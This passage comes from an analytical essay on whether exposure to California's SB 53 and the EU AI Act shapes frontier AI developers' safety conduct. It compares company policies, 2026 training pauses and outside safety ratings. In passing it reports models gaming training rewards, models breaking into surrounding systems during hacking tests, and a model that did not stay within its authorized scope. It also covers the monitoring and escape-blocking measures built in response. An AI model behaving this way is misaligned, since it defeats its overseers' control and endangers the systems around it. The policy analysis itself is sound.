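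Under Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, once a model crossed a capability threshold, the company had to adopt stricter safeguards before going further. PC Gamer quoted the original text as saying this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. A later version called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

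Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, removed that language. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic moved security strong enough to stop theft by hostile states into the recommendations, which it says it will "strive to advance". It will now adopt the stronger measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

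One reason Anthropic (2026) gave in its announcement was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic also said that the highest requirements would be very hard, and perhaps impossible, for one company to meet alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which called the top level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Finally, it blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate". It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act together, but they had not.

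This last reason makes the federal retreat part of the explanation, but in a different way from the regulatory-threat model. In that model, a firm cuts safety work because it no longer fears a law, whereas in Anthropic's account, the company had been counting on a law to bind its competitors, and a promise to stop alone made less sense without one. Both accounts predict that Anthropic would drop the promise, but neither explains the date very well. Anthropic imposed its costly ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, four months into the retreat, and kept the pause language for another nine months. The rising cost of the pledge explains the timing better than a falling legal threat does. In terms of the earlier inequality, C < p × K, the cost C was almost nothing while a pause was a remote possibility, but it had risen sharply by February 2026, when Anthropic's models were much closer to the thresholds.

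How much the public lost when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause depends on whether it would ever have paused. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version also let it do so when a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely. They say the promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. But they also note that many people had understood the promise as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them. A real pause would also have shown governments that the danger was serious, in a way that a report cannot.

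Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It added a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. Outsiders must review a report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has redacted a lot of the text. Williams and Freund note that the reports contain roughly what SB 53 and the EU Code already require firms to tell regulators. Version 3.0 no longer covers nuclear and radiological weapons, but the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic wrote for the law still does.

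Most of the promises that firms dropped had no law behind them, and the new reports are close to what the law already requires. This is what we would expect from the content test if law shapes effort. But Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports, while the reports that regulators receive are confidential, and a company concerned only with compliance would have had no reason to publish them.

### OpenAI's clause about its competitors

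OpenAI had made its promises conditional ten months earlier. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the competitor's.

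If OpenAI's filters stopped 95 percent of dangerous requests and a competitor's stopped 50 percent (invented numbers), the requirement to stay ahead would let OpenAI drop to 51 percent. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent that, but it becomes easier to satisfy as the competitor gets worse, because criminals who can already get help elsewhere gain less from weaker filters at OpenAI. The least careful firm's safeguards could thus become the minimum for the others. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework attacked the clause, among other points.

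Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic is enough to explain why both added similar clauses. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, three months into the federal retreat, which fits the threat explanation, but Anthropic had added its own in October 2024, when Biden was still president.

The same OpenAI document contains a promise stricter than anything in American law. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in biology, hacking or self-improvement, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had to act on that promise in the summer of 2026.

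KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on severe AI risks, had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. OpenAI made its change before SB 53 existed, while Meta made its change after the law had made a company's framework enforceable.

### Whether the laws allowed it

Neither change broke California law. SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework if it publishes its reasons, and it does not require a company to promise a pause or keep such a promise forever. OpenAI added its clause five months before Newsom signed the bill. Anthropic made its change after the law took effect, but it changed a voluntary policy separate from the framework it had designated for the law. Even if SB 53 had covered that policy, Anthropic would have complied, because it published the new text and its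 reasons on the same day.

The EU Code is harder to reconcile with the new policies, because signers promise not to proceed with a model that exceeds their own risk limit. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can report that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high and still release its next model. It could argue that the Code concerns the risk from its own model, which might add little to the total. OpenAI, whose governance framework bars release if the remaining risk is unacceptable, could make the same argument about a careless competitor. Signers write their own criteria under the Code, so the AI Office would have to decide whether a competitor's conduct is a legitimate criterion. It has had the power to pursue the question since August 2026, but only for models that fall under the Act.

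### The pauses of 2026

Two firms stopped some work during the same period that they were loosening their written promises to stop. The table lists these decisions alongside what governments were doing at the time.

| Decision | When | Reason the firm gave | Legal background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic froze changes to its training environments | About a month from April | Too many environments rewarded cheating | White House asking Congress to displace state AI laws |
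| OpenAI paused some training | Two weeks after the July attack on Hugging Face | The attack, and signs that its Astra model might be a Critical hacking risk | FRONTIER Act introduced; hearing in California |
| OpenAI held its largest training run | Until August 28 | Needed better security and more evidence of good behavior | EU able to impose fines from August 2 |
| Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, reported August 31 | Break-ins by its own models | EU questions to developers from August 24 |
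| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | FTC investigation; California subpoena |

OpenAI's pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. The company says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it first stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restarted each type of work as it judged it safe. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered all training with tools. Software now inspects the model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, they are supposed to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20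 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

OpenAI attributes the pause to the attack and Astra's abilities, and mentions no law. This is weak evidence that law played no part, because companies seldom admit to fearing regulators, and three days later OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53. The order of events is more helpful. The two-week pause followed the attack, and OpenAI did not say until August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The attack therefore explains the first pause, and the voluntary promise to halt at the Critical level may help explain why the largest run stayed on hold for longer.

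OpenAI did not follow that promise quite as written. In 2025 it had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On August 18 it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1 it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level but judged the model safe enough to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test modeled on the July attack, in which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. These are OpenAI's own figures, from simulations with the safeguards against hacking switched off.

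OpenAI's accident led directly to safety work at Anthropic, without a regulator in between. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure prompted the investigation in which Anthropic found its own models' break-ins. Anthropic paused training and outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and built software that blocks an attempted escape before the model can carry it out. Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second leading laboratory to reveal a pause in training.

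The same post has the best evidence that something other than fear of the law was involved, because Anthropic had given up training time and product work months before the July attack. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing that the model had learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. The federal threat was then near its weakest. No law in California or Europe required any of this, although the EU Code requires signers to protect their models' weights.

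Anthropic disclosed these steps only on August 31, when it had an interest in looking careful, and outsiders cannot check how much the steps cost. They also served the company's commercial interests, since a model that cheats in training makes a worse product and stolen weights would seriously harm any developer. The spring work largely overlooked tests run by outside partners, where the break-ins happened. Anthropic later admitted that its checks before release had given it no warning of misbehavior this severe.

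Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal safety tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had advertised staying within authorized limits as one of Astra's strengths, and a successor that did so unreliably would have been hard to sell to businesses. By late September, another attack would also have brought far more legal trouble than the first. Safety, sales and liability were all reasons to hold the model back, so it is unclear which mattered most.

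### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more lasting measure. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, while Elon Musk replied only "Dario is right".

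Having a permanent outside team inside the firm goes beyond what SB 53 and the EU Code require. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was speeding up its own development, and a more capable group of agents behaving like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. Legal pressure may also have contributed, because the AI Office had asked developers in late August how much access they gave outside evaluators.

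Amodei asked governments to require the same of Anthropic's competitors, which does not fit a firm trying to head off a law. The request is still compatible with self-interest, because a firm that already bears the cost of evaluators gains when its competitors must bear it too. He also said that companies should set standards "in parallel with the regulatory route" because laws take time, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation with five elements, including mandatory audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Anthropic has also opposed broad federal preemption.

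Amodei's own explanation is reputation. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Altman's quick promise to match the evaluators fits that account. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi suspects that some candidates name a practice to seem a good cultural fit, which would make their stated reasons less reliable than Amodei believes. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and investors might value a reputation for safety, or at least the absence of scandal.

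Anthropic reported in November that it had begun working with embedded evaluators. How useful they are will depend partly on whether they can choose what to examine and publish findings the company dislikes. If evaluators accepted limits like those on the outside investigation of the July attack, companies would get most of the reputational benefit with little of the scrutiny.

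## Does a firm's exposure predict its conduct? The firms compared

Concern for safety, fear of the law and the wish for a good reputation could each explain Anthropic's embedded evaluators or OpenAI's pauses. One firm's history cannot separate these motives, but comparing firms might. If legal threat drives safety effort, the firms with the most to lose from the law should make the most effort.

### What each firm stands to lose

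The AI Act's maximum fine is 3 percent of a firm's worldwide revenue in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for firms with more than €500 million in revenue. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in about $403 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine is about $12.1 billion. California would have to prove some 12,100 violations of SB 53, at the full $1 million each, to reach that sum. A developer with €300 million in revenue faces a maximum fine of €15 million, or 5 percent of its revenue, because 3 percent would be only €9 million.

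The table applies this arithmetic to ten developers. The listed companies' revenue comes from their results for financial years that ended in 2025. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the table uses the annualized figure reported for the end of 2025, which overstates a fast-growing firm's revenue for the full year.

| Firm | Sells models in the EU? | EU Code | SB 53 maximum | Yearly revenue | Maximum EU fine |
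|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Signed | $1 million per violation, if covered | $717 billion | $21.5 billion |
| Google | Yes | Signed | $1 million per violation | $403 billion | $12.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Yes | Signed | $1 million per violation, if covered | $282 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Meta | Yes | Refused | $1 million per violation, probably covered | $201 billion | $6.0 billion |
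| Alibaba | Yes | Not signed | $1 million per violation, if covered | $137 billion | $4.1 billion |
| OpenAI | Yes | Signed | $1 million per violation | About $20 billion | $600 million |
| Anthropic | Yes | Signed | $1 million per violation | About $9 billion | $270 million |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | $1 million per violation | No reliable figure | At least €15 million |
| Mistral | Yes, its home market | Signed | Probably not covered | Probably under €500 million | €15 million |
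| DeepSeek | Yes, as free downloads | Not signed | Probably not covered | No reliable figure | Probably €15 million |

Some entries in the California column are judgments, because developers seldom publish how much computing they used to train a model. Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba easily exceed the law's revenue threshold, but it is unclear whether any of them has trained a model of its own with more than 10^26 operations. xAI declares in its framework that it complies with SB 53, so it evidently considers itself covered.

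The maximum fine is a crude measure of exposure. Amazon ranks first although most of its revenue comes from shopping and cloud computing. A regulator would also rarely impose the full amount. The ranking changes quickly too. Meta's maximum was just under $5 billion based on its 2024 revenue, and a year of growth added about $1 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic grew much faster in 2026, so their maximums will be far higher for a fine decided in 2027.

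A fine set as a percentage of revenue takes the same share from every large firm, so a 3 percent fine should hurt Anthropic about as much as it hurts Meta. California's fixed fine of $1 million weighs more heavily on smaller firms, but it is tiny for all of them, at about 0.011 percent of Anthropic's revenue and 0.00025 percent of Alphabet's. Whether Meta is more exposed than Anthropic therefore depends on whether managers think in dollars or in shares of revenue.

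### How outsiders grade the firms

The broadest ratings come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It rates nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for keeping control of far more capable systems, governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts read the evidence on each firm and gave letter grades. The institute converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 4.3 and averaged them, and no firm scored above a C+. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and some did not grade every area.

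The index relies mostly on what firms publish, plus a survey that five of the nine answered, so it is hard to tell whether a low-scoring firm does little or just discloses little. For example, the Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how much firms spend on protecting their model weights because they rarely disclose it. The index's evidence ends on June 3, 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, xAI's rewritten framework and Meta's second safety report.

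Using this index to test the effect of law is somewhat circular, because signing the EU Code is itself one of the indicators. Signing is one of ten indicators in one of six areas, so if all indicators counted equally, moving from the worst grade to the best on that item would directly add only about 0.07 (4.3 ÷ 60) to a firm's overall score, compared with Anthropic's lead of 1.34 over Meta. But the index also grades firms on their frameworks, whistleblowing policies and incident reporting, and the experts received lists of the matching provisions in the EU Code and the state laws as background. Another indicator covers a firm's stance on AI safety regulation, so a firm can lose points for opposing the laws whose effect is being tested. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

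*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored only the text of twelve firms' safety frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework earns between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion, and a phrase like "we may consider" earns less than a definite commitment. The median score was 18 percent. A firm that copied the best clause any competitor had written on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so an unrealistic standard does not fully explain the low scores.

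This method treats all firms alike, but it cannot show whether a firm keeps its commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The scores are also dated, because the researchers used Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which still contained the promise to pause, and finished before most firms had written documents for SB 53. Their criteria overlap with parts of the EU Code, but they leave a full comparison to later work. The researchers work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent, ahead of Google and Meta.

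Transparency is related to safety effort but distinct from it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, checked whether 13 companies disclosed 100 specific things, from the size of their training data to their rules for acceptable use. Companies that had signed the EU Code scored somewhat higher than those that had not. The seven full signers averaged about 49 out of 100, and the five companies that had signed nothing averaged about 34. But two of the signers, IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, scored 95 and 72. Without them, the signers' average falls to about 36, only slightly above the non-signers' average. Wan and colleagues think the Code was too recent to have affected how much firms disclosed.

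All three ratings depend heavily on documents. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that instead tests the models themselves. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, one test measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 percent of cases and Anthropic's two best-known models in 4.1 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google did best on another test, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the model reads. These attacks succeeded less than 3 percent of the time against two of its Gemini 4 models. The tracker measures only how models behave under test, not a firm's security or how it decides on a release. Nvidia helped develop some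 of Gray Swan's new benchmarks, although its own open models did badly.

### Where exposure and grades agree

The next table compares each firm's maximum EU fine with its overall score from the Future of Life Institute and its framework score from Stelling and colleagues.

| Firm | Maximum EU fine | Overall safety score, 0 to 4.3 | Framework score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $21.5 billion | No score | 18% |
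| Google | $12.1 billion | 2.01 | 20% |
| Microsoft | $8.5 billion | No score | 18% |
| Meta | $6.0 billion | 1.32 | 21% |
| Alibaba | $4.1 billion | 0.87 | No framework |
| OpenAI | $600 million | 2.28 | 33% |
| Anthropic | $270 million | 2.66 | 34% |
| xAI | At least €15 million | 0.65 | 16% |
| Mistral | €15 million | 0.33 | No framework |
| DeepSeek | Probably €15 million | 0.47 | No framework |

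Exposure predicts conduct best when it is defined simply as being covered by California's law, SB 53. The five graded firms that the law covers or probably covers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) have an average grade of 1.78. The other four (Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Chinese developer Z.ai) average 0.64. If five of the nine firms were picked at random, they would rank at least as well as the covered firms in 4 of the 126 possible selections, or about 3 percent.

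But the five covered firms are also the five American ones, and they include the richest developers with the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had the three highest grades in the institute's previous edition, from the winter of 2025, before SB 53 took effect. They may have been preparing for the law, but all three had published frameworks before California passed any such law.

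Firms' conduct matches a specific legal duty more closely on whistleblowing. SB 53 requires large developers to protect certain employees who report dangers and to run an anonymous channel for them. The institute rated each firm's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. Alibaba and Mistral averaged 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. These scores are roughly what one would expect if the California law mattered, and firms promote whistleblowing policies voluntarily less often than safety tests.

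Even here the details fit less well. xAI averaged only 1.0, although the law covers it. The law requires firms to send monthly updates to an employee who reports anonymously, which is hard to do without a two-way channel, yet Anthropic was the only covered firm to earn any points for anonymous two-way reporting. Google, OpenAI and Meta may have such channels without describing them publicly, since the law does not require firms to publish their whistleblowing policies.

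### Where they part

The comparison between Meta and Anthropic is the opposite of what the threat explanation predicts, at least in dollars. Meta's maximum EU fine is about 22 times Anthropic's, but Anthropic's overall score is twice Meta's and its framework score is 13 points higher. Amazon faces the largest maximum fine, but its framework scored only 18 percent, the median.

Measuring the threat by a possible order restricting a firm's models in Europe, rather than by the fine, explains why Anthropic and OpenAI score above the technology giants, but not why Mistral and DeepSeek score near the bottom. Anthropic and OpenAI earn nearly all their money from models, so such an order would hit their whole business there, whereas Amazon could still sell books and server space. But Mistral and DeepSeek also depend mainly on their models. Mistral fits the explanation worst, because its home market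 is the EU and it signed the whole Code, yet it received the lowest score of the nine firms, behind three Chinese developers. The institute calls this "European dissonance". As noted earlier, the Code's safety chapter may not apply to Mistral's models, which would legally excuse its missing framework. In that case, European exposure has produced little safety effort where the Code's duties don't apply.

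Comparing firms with similar exposure is more informative. Google and Meta both sell advertising and consumer services across Europe, and both could face fines in the billions. Google signed the Code and Meta refused, but two assessments disagree on which firm behaves better. Google leads clearly in the institute's index, partly because of its safety research and testing. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead, because Meta described concrete scenarios of how a catastrophe might happen while Google's wording left it more discretion.

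xAI and Anthropic also faced the same California law and the same EU safety chapter, which both had signed. Their scores are 0.65 and 2.66. Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba, scored higher than xAI. This is strong evidence that a legal duty does not by itself make a firm careful, though the documents on which the experts relied predate xAI's most thorough attempt to follow the Code.

Changes over time show a similar pattern. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. In that period, SB 53 took effect for both firms and European enforcement drew nearer. Part of xAI's fall was unrelated to severe risks. The institute had added an indicator for major incidents, and the experts gave xAI a failing grade on current harms after the flood of Grok images.

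A rank correlation puts a number on the overall fit. It compares the firms' order on two lists, and runs from 1 when the orders are identical to −1 when they are opposite:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of firms and d is the difference between a firm's place on one list and its place on the other. Seven firms have an overall score and a usable place in the order of fines: Google, Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. Google, Meta and Alibaba each come two places lower for conduct than for exposure. OpenAI comes two places higher and Anthropic four places higher, while xAI and Mistral hold sixth and seventh place on both lists. The squares add up to 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 16, or 32, so ρ is 1 − 192 ÷ 336, or 0.43.

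The same calculation with framework scores for Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI gives about −0.18. The more exposed firms do slightly worse on this measure, though they did somewhat better on the previous one.

### The Chinese developers

DeepSeek and Alibaba should show what firms do when European and American law has little force over them. Neither appears on the European Commission's list of signatories to the Code, and the Future of Life Institute found no public position on it from either. Neither joined the Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework. Z.ai did join, but still had not published a framework two years later.

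DeepSeek and Alibaba publish a good deal about their models but less about the risks. Both release model weights that anyone can download, so outsiders can study the models directly. In the transparency index, both earned 75 percent of the points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, while OpenAI, Google and xAI earned none. DeepSeek earned 44 percent for disclosing the computing behind its model, third among the 13 companies. On risks, Alibaba earned no points and DeepSeek 20 percent, compared with 60 percent for Anthropic and OpenAI. The experts credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

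This pattern fits the exposure test fairly well. Firms that face little pressure from Brussels or Sacramento publish technical details that attract developers but little about severe risks. Chinese rules do, however, require them to register algorithms with the government, pass a security assessment before launch and label AI-generated content. Penalties can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, a higher percentage than the EU's. The institute reports that no binding national rule in China yet addresses severe risks from the most capable models.

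A Chinese developer therefore has strong reasons to satisfy its regulator and few to publish a document about losing control of a model. The institute suggests that voluntary pledges are scarce in China partly because firms there have a different relationship with the state. A Chinese firm may report to officials what an American firm would put on its website, and outside graders would not see it. The contrast with American firms could thus be evidence that law shapes what firms do, although it reflects the effect of Chinese law as much as the absence of Western law.

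The group is also less sheltered than its place in the comparison suggests. European officials included Chinese firms among those they questioned about safety in 2026. On paper, the EU could fine Alibaba over $4 billion, because the cap on fines is based on worldwide revenue, including revenue from its Chinese online shops. The Commission would probably struggle to collect that from a company with most of its assets in China. A fair measure of Alibaba's exposure should allow for this, but nobody has published one. The result depends considerably on how Alibaba's exposure is judged, since moving it from third to last in the ranking by maximum fine would raise the correlation with overall scores from 0.43 to 0.57.

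### What so few firms can show

Even a correlation of 0.57 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. With seven firms, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 before chance would produce one that strong, positive or negative, less than 5 percent of the time. The result also depends heavily on one company. If Anthropic had ranked fifth for conduct instead of first, and the firms ranked second to fifth had each moved up a place, the correlation would have risen from 0.43 to 0.79, enough to reach that threshold.

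A correlation of 0.43 would be statistically significant with about 22 firms. But only about ten companies make models advanced enough for the Commission's safety questions, so the sample cannot grow much unless it includes firms with few duties to obey. The lack of a significant correlation is not evidence that exposure has no effect, because a moderate effect would usually go undetected in a sample this small.

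Comparing more firms would not solve the problem that firms partly choose their exposure. Meta once kept certain models out of Europe, xAI signed only one of the Code's three chapters, and any developer can decide where to launch a product. Signing the Code also costs less for a firm that already does careful work. In a hypothetical example, full compliance with the safety chapter costs $100 million a year. A firm that already spends $90 million on the same work would pay $10 million more, while one that spends $20 million would pay $80 million more. The first firm is much more likely to sign, so signers will look more careful than non-signers even if signing doesn't change what any firm does.

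The ratings add a bias in the same direction. SB 53 requires firms to publish a framework, and all the document-based ratings give points for publishing one, so a firm could raise its grade by publishing an account of what it already did. That may be useful, since outsiders can then hold the firm to it, but only the firm's paperwork would have changed. The same bias works against firms that signed the EU Code, because their fullest documents go to the AI Office in confidence.

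### A study that could find an effect

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett had better data when they studied self-regulation in American industry. Their theory is that firms restrain themselves when citizens could easily organize to demand a law. They measured this threat in each state by membership in conservation groups, reasoning that people who already belong to one can start a campaign more easily. They compared membership with factories' releases of toxic chemicals and found that a greater threat led firms to release less.

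The design has several advantages over a comparison of AI firms. The threat of a law varied across the states, so the results did not depend on the habits of one or two companies. A company cannot easily move a chemical plant to escape local politics, so it had less control over its exposure than an AI developer that chooses where to launch. The outcome was a physical quantity that federal law required factories to report, whether or not they wanted it public. However, factories estimated many of their own emissions. Membership in conservation groups may also measure more than the threat of a law, because a state with many conservationists may also have managers and customers who dislike pollution for its own sake.

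AI safety varies much less from place to place, because a developer trains one model for nearly all its markets. Researchers would have to look at the safety work a firm can confine to one region, chiefly its filters and account monitoring. They could send the same set of dangerous requests to each firm's service from European and American accounts every month and count the refusals. Comparing each firm with itself would remove differences in company culture. But the most important date, August 2, 2026, has passed, and unless someone saved such results beforehand, researchers cannot tell whether the start of European fines changed the gap between the two regions.

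Another approach is to study a duty that covers many more companies. The EU requires a training-data summary from nearly every provider of a general-purpose model, and by Mondaq's count the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about missing ones. With 50 providers, a correlation of about 0.28 would be significant at the 5 percent level. Researchers would need to use each provider's share of sales in Europe from before the AI Act became law, so that firms could not have adjusted it in response, and grade the summaries without knowing which firm wrote which. The study would test whether exposure improves a copyright disclosure. It might reveal little about severe risks, where companies have different reasons to be careful and different things to hide.

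For severe risks, Illinois may offer the best remaining chance to test whether exposure to a law predicts a firm's conduct. Its yearly compliance audits begin in 2028 for developers with over $500 million in revenue. Researchers could run independent tests, such as Gray Swan's, on the models of firms above and below that line throughout 2027, then repeat them after the audits start. The two groups would be small and would already differ, so the useful measure would be how much each firm changed. The first tests would cost little compared with what the firms spend on safety, but they have to be run before the audits begin.
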